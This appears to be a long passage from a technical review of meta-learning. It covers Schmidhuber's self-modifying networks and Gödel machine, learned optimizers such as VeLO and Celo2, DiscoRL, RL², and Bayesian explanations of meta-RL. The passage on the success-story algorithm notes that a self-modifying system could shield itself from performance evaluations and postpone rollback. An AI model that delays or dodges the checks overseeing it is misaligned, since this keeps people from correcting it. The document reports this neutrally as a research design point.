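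Gradient descent sets only the network's initial weights for each training sequence. During the sequence, the network can change its weights by any procedure that its current weights encode, and training favours initial weights that lead to a low total error. Schmidhuber does not let the network change this error measure, writing that "there is no way of making everything adaptive". He argues that learning requires the search to always favour procedures that receive better evaluations.

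This check uses the total error over a whole sequence of self-modifications and never tests an individual change. It assumes that the training sequences represent later use. Gradient descent may also stop at a poor solution that no small change improves, and Schmidhuber expected the design to have many of these. The method also needs a lot of computation, since a network with 10,000 connections would have to track 100 million derivatives. *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993) calls the design a "thought experiment" and leaves practical trials for later. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), a paper on learned optimizers, describes the design as perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but adds that its generality makes the learning rules very difficult to train.

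Schmidhuber's main criticism of his own system was that it trained on fixed sequences. At the end of each one, it essentially threw away the weights the network had produced by modifying itself. He suggested comparing these weights with the best earlier ones and keeping whichever performed better, but he would have preferred a system that learned from one continuous stream of experience.

### Undoing changes that do not speed up reward

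The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber developed from 1994, works on such a stream. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a system that acts in an environment and occasionally receives a reward. Its *policy* is the set of adjustable components that determine how it acts, typically probabilities for its possible actions. Some actions change the policy itself, and before each change the system saves the old values so that it can restore them later.

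From time to time, the algorithm checks whether each surviving change marks the start of a period of faster reward. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the starting times of the surviving changes, from oldest to newest. After a check, the following must hold:

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < [R(t) − R(t₂)]/(t − t₂) < …

If the newest change breaks the pattern, the algorithm undoes it and tests the one before. Suppose a system changed its policy at time 100, when its total reward was 10, and again at time 200, when the total was 30. By time 300 the total is 45. The reward per step has been 45/300 = 0.15 over the whole period, 35/200 = 0.175 since the first change and 15/100 = 0.15 since the second. The algorithm undoes the second change and keeps the first. If the total had reached 60, the rates would have been 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, and the algorithm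 would have kept both changes.

The algorithm credits an early change with all later reward, including reward that depends on later changes the early one made possible. It also counts the time the system spends learning, so a slow learning method lowers the reward rate that the algorithm uses to evaluate it.

The guarantee covers only the record up to the latest check. Schmidhuber and colleagues assume that changes that have survived so far will remain useful. They acknowledge that the system has only one experience by which to judge each change. A rise in reward may therefore have another cause, such as an easier environment. A system that never changes its policy trivially satisfies the condition. The algorithm does not ensure that reward keeps rising or that the system finds the best policy.

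In one experiment, a program searched a maze for goals at increasing distances from the start. After each success, it raised the probability of the instructions that had worked. The researchers gradually added goals over a series of 40 rounds. At the best learning rate for each version, the program took 1.82 million steps to complete the series with this method alone, and 0.87 million when the success-story algorithm could undo changes. It ended with 996 changes in force without the algorithm and 63 with it. After the program found the fifth goal, for instance, its search had become too specialized in the simplest instructions for reaching that goal. The algorithm reversed some of that specialization when too much time passed without new reward, which made the sixth goal easier to find.

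A second experiment let the system build its own learning procedures from simple instructions, including one that raised the probability of another instruction. The tasks progressed from computing x + y to computing (x + y − z)⁸. After about 100 million trials, the system computed the last function almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of self-modification, because only the system started with easier tasks. Of the roughly 500,000 changes the system made to itself, about 200 remained at the end. It used the self-modifying instruction much more often soon after the start, and less often when there was little left to learn.

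The system could also influence when the checks took place. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that a series of self-modifications can "temporarily protect the learner from performance evaluations" and from having its old policy restored. They wanted this flexibility because nobody knows in advance how long a useful change will take to produce a benefit. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) also presents it as an advantage, because the system can learn to wait until its reward statistics are reliable. However, a harmful change can remain in effect between checks. In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the delay at five nonzero rewards, but the system still determined when each series of changes ended and the count began.

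The 1997 paper opens with a limit on how well any method can generalize. Solutions to arbitrary problems almost never have information in common, so experience with one problem almost never helps with the next. Learning to learn can therefore succeed only on sequences of related tasks, which Schmidhuber and colleagues call "friendly". They add that such sequences are common in "our own highly atypical and regular universe".

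### Making only changes with a proof

The success-story algorithm relied on growing statistical evidence, which did not guarantee that its self-improvements were theoretically optimal. Schmidhuber gives this as the motivation for his next design, the Gödel machine of 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves in 1931.

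The machine starts with a set of axioms and a program that searches for proofs. Schmidhuber's survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) explains that the axioms describe the hardware, the initial software and whatever is known about the environment. They also state the goal as a utility function, which can be any formal measure the user chooses, such as expected future reward. The search program systematically generates programs, each paired with a proof. When a proof shows that running its paired program would increase utility, the machine runs that program to rewrite its own code.

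The proof must show both that the new code is better than the old and that rewriting now is more useful than continuing to search for a different rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore describes every such rewrite as globally optimal. A rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher, provided that the proof accounts for this consequence.

This guarantee is much stronger than that of the success-story algorithm because it covers expected results, not only past ones. But it depends on the axioms, and if they describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite. The user also chooses the utility function, and the proof cannot establish that the choice was good.

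The machine also misses any useful rewrite whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber limits his claims about speed to cases where the usefulness of a faster method "is provable at all". But *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* also asserts that if the machine has no provably useful rewrite, humans will not find one either. That would follow if humans had to prove the value of every change from the same axioms, but programmers often try a change, measure the result and keep it if it works, as the success-story algorithm does.

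## Learned optimizers, 2016 to 2026

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and researchers usually design it by trial and error. Adam, a standard choice, scales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients and their squares. From 2016, several groups trained small neural networks to replace such rules. People still define the loss that the learned rule is supposed to lower, but the rule can fail to lower it.

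### An LSTM that outputs weight changes

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, built on the work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, whose LSTM learned new functions in its activations. In the 2016 design, the LSTM instead changes the weights θ of a second network:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + g(t)

One step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the second network on a batch of examples and computes the gradient of its loss for every weight.
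2. For each weight, a copy of the LSTM receives that weight's gradient, along with the copy's own hidden state from the previous step.
3. The copy outputs the change g(t) and a new hidden state.
4. The program adds g(t) to the weight.

The copies share the LSTM weights, φ, so an LSTM with two layers of 20 units can train a network of any size. Each copy has its own hidden state, which lets it respond to the history of the gradients it receives, much as Adam does with its running averages.

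The outer loop adjusts φ. It runs the whole process on a sample problem with loss f and adds up the losses along the way:

L(φ) = average over problems of [f(θ(1)) + f(θ(2)) + … + f(θ(T))]

Andrychowicz and colleagues mainly wanted a low final loss, but they scored every step because scoring only the last would have provided no training signal for the earlier ones. This also let them compute gradients over stretches of 20 steps in runs of 100. They trained the learned optimizer's parameters, φ, with Adam, a hand-written optimizer.

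The LSTM beat four standard optimizers with tuned learning rates on random quadratic functions and on a network with 20 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. It still beat them when the digit network had 40 hidden units or a second layer, and when training ran for 200 steps instead of 100. Another version learned to restyle photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in the style of a single image. It also worked well with a different style at 128 × 128 pixels, where it had to adjust 49,152 numbers instead of 12,288.

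The LSTM optimizer could no longer train the digit network well when Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the network's sigmoid units with ReLU units, even though the data and the loss stayed the same. A sigmoid unit's output levels off for large inputs, while a ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the loss also rose dramatically when the same optimizer ran for much longer than 200 steps.

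These failures occurred even though the inner objective was well specified. People had written the loss, and the program computed its gradient correctly at every step. But the LSTM only maps gradients to weight changes, and nothing in it checks that a change lowers the loss. Plain gradient descent is guaranteed to lower a smooth loss if its steps are small enough and its gradients exact, but the LSTM is not. Andrychowicz and colleagues noticed that it sometimes moved a weight in the opposite direction from Adam. The LSTM lowers the loss only to the extent that its training problems resemble the new one, even though its designers built it to optimize, unlike the mesa-optimizers that later worried safety researchers.

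### Learning only the starting point

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine left gradient descent in place and learned only where it starts. They called the method MAML, after the title of their paper, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) sets out its two loops. For each task, the inner loop takes an ordinary gradient step from the shared starting weights θ, using a few examples:

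θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the task's loss at θ)

The outer loop then tests θ′ on new examples from the same task. It updates θ, not θ′, to reduce the total test loss across tasks.

The best starting point can differ from the best compromise between the tasks. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, task A has the loss ½θ², task B has the loss (θ − 3)², and the step size α is 0.5. The sum of the two losses is smallest at θ = 2. One gradient step solves task B from any starting point, because θ − 0.5 × 2(θ − 3) = 3, but a step on task A only halves the distance to its solution at 0. MAML therefore starts at 0, where task A is already solved and task B is one step away.

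MAML is more constrained than the LSTM, so it is less able to find a better learning procedure but also has fewer ways to fail. On an unfamiliar task, its starting point may be poor, but it still adapts by gradient descent on that task's own loss.

### Unstable gradients

To train an optimizer by gradient descent, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in φ would affect the loss many steps later. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, explain the difficulty with the simplest possible case, in which the only thing to learn is the learning rate α of plain gradient descent. If the loss has curvature h, meaning that its gradient changes at the rate h, then each step multiplies the effect of any earlier change by

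1 − αh

Where the loss surface curves downwards, h is negative and this factor is greater than 1. A factor of 1.1 compounded over 100 steps magnifies the effect almost 14,000 times.

A second example has a loss with two valleys. With low momentum, the optimizer settles in the nearer valley, and with slightly more it rolls into the deeper one. Near the boundary, a tiny change in momentum changes the final loss abruptly, so the gradient is enormous but gives little information about which setting is best. Metz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small neural network trained with Adam, where learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 led to drastically different networks after only 40 steps.

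The usual remedy was to split each run into short windows and compute the gradient within each one. This limits the magnification but ignores any effect a change has after its window ends. In one test, the outer loop began with a learning rate close to the best value for Adam, but training on short windows lowered it and made the results worse.

Metz and colleagues instead smoothed the outer loss by averaging it over random variations of φ. They estimated the gradient of this average partly with an *evolution strategy*, which tries random variations of φ and moves φ toward those that give lower losses. This method does not trace effects back through the run, so it avoids the repeated multiplication. They combined this estimate with the ordinary gradient, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy. On runs of 10,000 steps, the resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers faster,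 in actual running time, than tuned hand-designed optimizers.

### Short-horizon bias

Training an optimizer can require thousands of practice runs, so researchers kept each run far shorter than real training. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that this favours greedy optimizers, which reduce the loss quickly at first and then make little progress. Better gradients do not correct this bias if the outer loop still scores optimizers on short runs.

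They analysed a *noisy quadratic*, a bowl-shaped loss that is steeper in some directions than in others:

loss = ½ Σ hᵢ(θᵢ − cᵢ)²

The true minimum is at zero, but at each step the optimizer sees a minimum cᵢ that random noise has shifted. This imitates training on small batches of examples, each of which gives a slightly different gradient. If the noise has variance σ², a step of plain gradient descent changes the average squared distance from the true minimum as follows:

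new average of θ² = (1 − αh)² × (old average of θ²) + α²h²σ²

The first term is the distance that remains after the step, and the second is the error that the noise adds. A high learning rate speeds up progress in shallow directions, where h is small, but also increases the error from noise in steep ones.

A case with two directions shows the effect. The steep direction has h = 1, noise with a variance of 1, and an average θ² of 1 at the start. The shallow direction has h = 0.01 and no noise, and starts at a distance of 20. The total loss is then 2.5, leaving out the part due to noise in the measurement itself, which no optimizer can remove. It changes as follows:

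| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 2.46 | 2.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 throughout | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.24 |
| 1 for 200 steps, then 0.1 | 2.46 | 2.14 | 0.06 |

An outer loop that scored the optimizer after one step or ten would select the rate of 0.1, because that rate quickly averages out the noise in the steep direction. But at that rate, the optimizer has covered only about a fifth of the distance in the shallow direction after 250 steps. The best schedule covers that distance first and averages out the noise at the end, so it scores worse early on.

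Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. The greedy schedule, which minimized the loss one step ahead, ended at a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best fixed settings. The schedule fitted to the whole run ended at 4.25. They proved that the greedy schedule is optimal if the curvature of the loss and the noise are both the same in every direction, and earlier work had shown that it is also optimal without noise. Neural network training normally has both noise and uneven curvature. They also fitted learning-rate schedules for a digit classifier. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with the schedule chosen for its results at 100 steps than with the one chosen for its results at 20,000.

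This bias arises because the outer loop's score covers only the beginning of training, not because the outer loop optimizes poorly. Wu and colleagues warn that it would be dangerous to rely on poor outer optimization to avoid the bias, because any improvement in that optimization would then make the final results worse. The bias matters much less for MAML, which people use when they want good results after a few steps.

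### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) at Google used far more computation to address both difficulties. They ran every practice problem to its end, scored only the final training loss, and estimated gradients with evolution strategies. For each weight matrix in the network that VeLO is training, an LSTM with 512 units produces the weights of a tiny network, which then computes the change to each weight in the matrix. The LSTM's inputs include the current loss and the fraction of training completed.

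A program generated the practice problems by randomly combining network types, datasets, loss functions and sizes. Each update of VeLO drew on 10,000 to 40,000 of these problems. Training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 standard problems, each small enough to run on one chip in under an hour. VeLO needed fewer steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them. It was more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the problems, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of Adam. VeLO had no programmed step-size schedule, but it learned to take smaller steps at the beginning and end of training.

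It did worse on problems unlike its practice:

- **Larger models.** VeLO fell behind hand-designed optimizers above about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights it was unstable, and it did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, Adafactor. Very few practice problems were even 5% as large as the 500-million-weight limit.
- **Longer runs.** Its longest practice runs had 200,000 steps. On a network that predicted the energies of crystals, runs of that length or longer gave worse results than shorter ones.
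- **Continued training.** VeLO had always started from random weights. Restarting it on a partly trained network often made the loss jump.
- **Reinforcement learning.** In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk. With VeLO it learned only to stand still.

An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), was less favourable to VeLO even on ordinary problems. It compared VeLO with five standard optimizers at their default settings on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark, and found that VeLO was not consistently better or faster. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, VeLO's training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. VeLO had the lowest training loss on a task with molecular graphs, although this was the one MLCommons task on which its developers had found it worse than Adam. Unlike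 Rezk and colleagues, the developers had tuned Adam, so how well a learned optimizer compares with its competitors depends partly on how carefully they are tuned.

Rezk and colleagues also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning, because the user has to specify the number of training steps in advance. They tried 100% and 75% of the number that would fit in the time allowed. On one task, VeLO reached the target training loss in time only with the larger number, and on another only with the smaller one. Scoring VeLO on the final loss had removed the incentive for greedy updates, but it had also made the optimizer depend on having the number of steps set in advance.

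### Cheaper optimizers and larger tests

Later researchers reduced the computation needed for outer training by giving the learned rule less to control. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimated that VeLO's outer training used about ten times the computation used for GPT-3. Their own optimizer, Celo2, was trained in 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks, in which small networks classified images of 8 × 8 pixels. The learned part is a tiny network whose output the program rescales to a standard size. The user chooses the learning rate and its schedule, so the learned rule no longer controls the setting that short-horizon scoring distorts most. An earlier version that also learned the schedule had failed on large tasks.

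Celo2 also borrows heavily from hand-written methods. It uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, for some weights. For weight matrices, it uses the main step of Muon, a hand-designed optimizer from 2024. This step adjusts each update so that it has a similar strength in every direction. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in the input to this step. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned part added very little in that test.

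Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) returned to the two old difficulties in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*. Their training method, ELO, saves the state of a practice run at its lowest loss and often starts later runs from there, so that the optimizer gets more practice at the stages where it tends to fail. On its own, this made the outer gradients unstable, so they began by training the optimizer to imitate AdamW or Muon and gradually switched to scoring it on the loss.

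*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes a design that needs even less compute and was meta-trained on tasks of only 160 steps. The table compares it with the others on language models.

| Optimizer | Outer training | Weights in the test model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | About 4,000 TPU-months | 8 billion | Worse than untuned Adafactor |
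| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than AdamW and VeLO |
| Celo2 trained with ELO | Under 7 GPU-hours | 1.3 billion | Better than Celo2 and AdamW, worse than Muon |
| Gradient-history optimizer | 0.87 GPU-hours | 85 million | Equal to Adam, if Adam trains the input and output layers |

ELO's version of Celo2 beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. Small tests can overstate the benefits of hand-designed optimizers too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

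The largest models with published training methods use hand-designed optimizers. Bresnu, Veldurthi and colleagues (2026) used Muon to train Arcee Trinity Large, which has 400 billion weights. According to NVIDIA, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-5 also used Muon. Companies that keep their methods private may use other kinds of optimizers, but there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model with a learned optimizer.

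### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward does not directly specify how to change an agent's weights. A learning rule has to turn rewards into a loss, typically by having the agent predict its future reward and comparing the prediction with what happens. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) explored whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as reward prediction. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale.

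Each DiscoRL agent chooses actions and makes extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's outputs and rewards and defines the loss for both the actions and the predictions. Many agents share one meta-network while each learns in its own environment. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network to improve the agents' performance. Researchers can then use the trained meta-network as the learning rule for new agents.

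In DiscoRL, people write the rewards, but the loss that each agent minimizes is learned, whereas VeLO learns how to lower a loss that people write. Oh and colleagues found that some of the extra predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how varied the agent's future actions would be.

One rule, Disco57, was discovered from 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, from those games and two further collections of environments. The rules matched or outperformed leading hand-designed ones on several benchmarks, including environments not used to discover them. Discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (2026). The GREMLIN project followed the same procedure on a much smaller scale, with about 225 million steps of experience compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. Its agents had an easier task, because they received short lists of numbers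 instead of images.

Disco103 had mixed results when agents had to cooperate. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes a test in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. Teams trained with Disco103 scored 2.8 on average, while teams trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed method, scored 18.5. But with partners from outside their team, the Disco103 agents scored 9.96, more than three times as much as the MAPPO agents, which had settled into rigid routines with their own teammates. The test used one kitchen and a short training period, so it does not show which method would do better with more training.

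## Networks that learn in their activations, 2016 to 2020

In 2001, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell trained LSTMs that could then learn simple functions without changing their weights. Three 2016 papers revived this fixed-weight learning with larger networks and harder tasks. One trained a network to recognize new written characters from a single example. The other two trained agents that learned from rewards instead of correct answers.

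### Recognizing a character after one example

*One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues, 2016) used Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 written characters with only a few images of each. In each episode, a program picked five characters and gave them labels at random. The network received 50 images of these characters, one at a time, and had to label each one. The correct label for each image came with the next image, as in the 2001 experiments.

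Because the labels changed from one episode to the next, the slow weights could not store which label belonged to which character. The network had to hold each image in memory until its label arrived, store the two together, and retrieve the label when the same character reappeared. An LSTM has little room for such records, so Santoro and colleagues added an external memory, a table that the network reads through a mechanism much like attention. The network writes new records over the row it has used least or the one it has just read.

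After 100,000 training episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights and tested it on characters that were not in its training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of times a character had appeared in the episode. Random guessing would give 20%.

| | 1st time | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 98.1 |
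| LSTM | 24.4 | 49.5 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| Network without memory | 24.4 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 19.5 |
| People | 34.5 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 92.4 |

The network did better than chance even on a character's first appearance. An image that matches nothing in memory probably has a label that has not come up yet, and the human participants described using a similar strategy. The participants could not take notes or look back at earlier images and, unlike the network, had not practised on 100,000 episodes, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people and networks differ in general.

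### Rewards in place of answers

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds out how much reward its own action earned, but not what the best action would have been. It therefore has to explore. Two papers of November 2016 extended fixed-weight learning to this setting with nearly the same design. They were the work of Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. The second paper credits Cotter and Conwell and the 2001 work for the underlying idea, and Schmidhuber and colleagues for the term "meta-RL". In RL², training goes as follows:

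1. A program draws a new task, such as a maze, and clears the network's hidden state.
2. At each step, the network receives its current observation, its last action, the reward for that action and a signal that marks the end of an episode. It updates its hidden state and chooses the next action.
3. When one episode ends, another begins in the same maze. The hidden state carries over, so whatever the agent has found out remains available.
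4. After a fixed number of episodes, the program moves on to a new task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

The researchers then froze the weights and tested the agents on new tasks, where any improvement had to come from the activations. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. The reward in this design therefore both guides the outer loop's weight changes and provides the information the inner loop learns from.

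### Bandits

Both groups tested their agents on bandit problems, in which each lever, or arm, gives a reward with a fixed probability that the player does not know. Pulling an unfamiliar arm may yield less reward now but provide information useful later.

Statisticians have several good methods for this problem. The Gittins index gives the best strategy when the game has no fixed end and later rewards count for less. UCB1 adds a bonus to the estimated payoff of rarely tried arms. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each arm from the player's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Duan and colleagues compared these methods with a recurrent network of 256 units on 1,000 new problems in each setting. The table shows the average total reward.

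| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 49.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did about as well as the best methods in short games, though most of the other methods were not designed for these. It fell clearly behind in games with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

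Wang and colleagues used an LSTM with only 48 units. On bandits with two independent arms, the best five of 100 training configurations did better on average than Thompson sampling and UCB, but worse than the Gittins index. The researchers were more interested in tasks with a structure that an agent could learn to exploit. In one group of tasks, the two arms' payoff probabilities always added up to one, so each pull gave information about both. Agents trained on these tasks did better on them than agents trained on independent arms, but worse when the arms were independent.

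Another task had eleven arms and five pulls. Nine arms always paid 1, and a target arm, which changed from task to task, paid 5. The last arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the target. Pulling this arm first earns 0.55 on average and leaves four pulls for the target, for an average total of 20.55. A player who ignores it and tries the other ten arms one by one until the target turns up earns 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the target every time, although any other arm would have paid at least as much on the first pull.

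### Mazes and experiments from psychology

Duan and colleagues also trained an agent to find a target in small mazes, using only images of the view ahead. It had two attempts at each maze. In 1,000 test mazes, its successful routes took 52.4 steps on average at the first attempt and 39.1 at the second. In larger mazes than any it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly. But further attempts brought no more improvement, and the agent sometimes searched the maze again as if it had never found the target.

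Wang and colleagues borrowed a task that neuroscientists use to distinguish two kinds of learning. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the second does the reverse. One room usually contains a reward and the other rarely does. Suppose the agent chooses the second action, ends up in room A, and receives a reward. A simple *model-free* learner repeats actions that led to reward, so it would choose the second action again. A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of where actions lead, so it would switch to the first action, which is more likely to reach room A.

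The trained agent's choices followed the model-based pattern, even though a model-free algorithm had trained its weights. This does not prove that the agent planned ahead, because a model-free learner can make the same choices if its internal state already distinguishes the tasks in which room A gives the reward from those in which room B does. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way.

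They also adapted an experiment that the psychologist Harry Harlow published in 1949. Harlow repeatedly offered monkeys a choice between two objects, one of which always covered food, and then replaced both objects with new ones. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with a new pair to know which object to choose. Wang and colleagues gave their agent pairs of photographs that had never appeared in training. From the second trial onwards, the agent always chose the rewarded photograph. Even with the best settings, though, only 43% of training runs reached top performance with two stacked LSTMs, and 26% with one.

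### A theory of dopamine

In the standard account of reward learning in the brain, the chemical dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected, and this signal changes the strength of connections between neurons. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, suggest that its activity also tracks recent choices, rewards and the value of each option. The brain therefore seems to have two systems for learning from reward.

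In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex and closely linked regions over many tasks. In their theory, the activity in this network then becomes a second learning procedure, which does most of the learning within a single task.

They supported the theory with simulations. One reproduced an experiment in which people chose between two options whose payoff probabilities were stable for a while and then changed often. People used a higher learning rate during the changeable periods, adjusting their estimates more after each outcome. An LSTM with frozen weights did the same. About 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were, and suppressing the two units that tracked this most closely slowed its learning.

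The LSTM's inner learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the outer rate of 0.00005. The size of this gap is hard to interpret, because the outer rate scales changes to weights while the inner rate scales changes to estimated payoffs. A more telling result is that the inner rate rose and fell with conditions in the task, though no one had programmed it to.

The simulations aimed to reproduce general patterns and left out much of the brain's anatomy, so they show only that the theory is possible. A 2023 experiment by Hattori and colleagues supports the theory more directly. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports that learning from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. Learning within a session depended on the activity circulating there.

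### Why training produces a learner

Wang and colleagues wrote that the inner learning procedure "emerges naturally from the setup". In 2020, users of an online forum disputed how surprising such results were. Ortega and colleagues had already given a theory in 2019 that makes them much less surprising.

Suppose an agent is trained on bandits with two arms. In half of the training tasks, the left arm pays 75% of the time and the right arm 25%, and in the other half the probabilities are reversed. The agent is not told which kind of task it is in, and its hidden state is the same at the start of both. If it pulls the left arm first in 1,000 tasks of each kind, it will win in about 750 tasks where the left arm is better and in about 250 where it is worse. The left arm is therefore better in about three out of four of the tasks that begin with a win, which is the probability that Bayes' rule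 gives.

The agent's history is identical in all 1,000 of these tasks, so it has to follow the same strategy in all of them. The strategy with the highest average reward is the one an ideal Bayesian would choose. The same reasoning applies to every longer history. Training therefore favours agents that act as if updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule, even if they never calculate a probability.

The theory also explains exploration. Suppose one arm is known to pay 53% of the time, while the other's probability could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. If only one pull remains, the known arm is better, because the unknown arm pays 50% of the time on average. With two pulls left, using the known arm twice earns 1.06 on average. Trying the unknown arm first earns 0.5 on that pull. After a win, the coin rule from earlier, (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), raises its estimated probability to 2/3, and the agent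 should pull it again. After a loss, the agent should go back to the known arm. The total is

0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.53 ≈ 1.10

Exploring is therefore slightly better even with two pulls. If the outer loop scores the total reward over the whole task, it needs no separate reward for curiosity. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about RL², whose agents benefit from exploring quickly because later episodes also count.

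The argument describes the best possible agent, which training may not produce. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* gives two conditions for producing it: the network can express the ideal strategy, and the outer loop finds that strategy. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL²'s outer loop evidently did not find it. Ortega and colleagues add that behaviour on inputs absent from training, including longer sequences, depends on how well the network generalizes.

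### Comparing trained agents with ideal ones

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks that were simple enough for them to calculate the ideal strategy. On the bandits, the trained LSTMs earned almost exactly as much as the ideal agent. Networks from different training runs behaved differently at first but converged on the ideal strategy.

To compare the agents' internal states, the researchers trained a separate network to translate the states of one agent into those of the other. They then checked whether the translated state led to the same output. Translation from the LSTM to the ideal agent worked well. The reverse was less accurate, probably because LSTMs keep extra detail, as in the coin task.

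In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained LSTMs, tested as a check, also translated well into those of the ideal agent. A large random network tends to enter a different state after each history, so a good translator can recover the win and loss counts from that state. A close match between states therefore shows only that the necessary information is present. The outputs must also match before one can conclude that the agent uses the information as the ideal agent does.

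An agent that matched Bayes-optimal behavior perfectly could still be unsafe in unfamiliar conditions. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk. Such an agent values a certain reward of 1 the same as an even chance of 2 or nothing. It also does not become more cautious in situations it knows little about, because it acts as if it knew the relevant uncertainties. The paper describes changes to training that made agents sensitive to both risk and their own lack of knowledge. This matters in practice because, as Ortega and colleagues had argued, an agent trained in an imperfect simulator should explore the real world carefully.

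### In-context reinforcement learning

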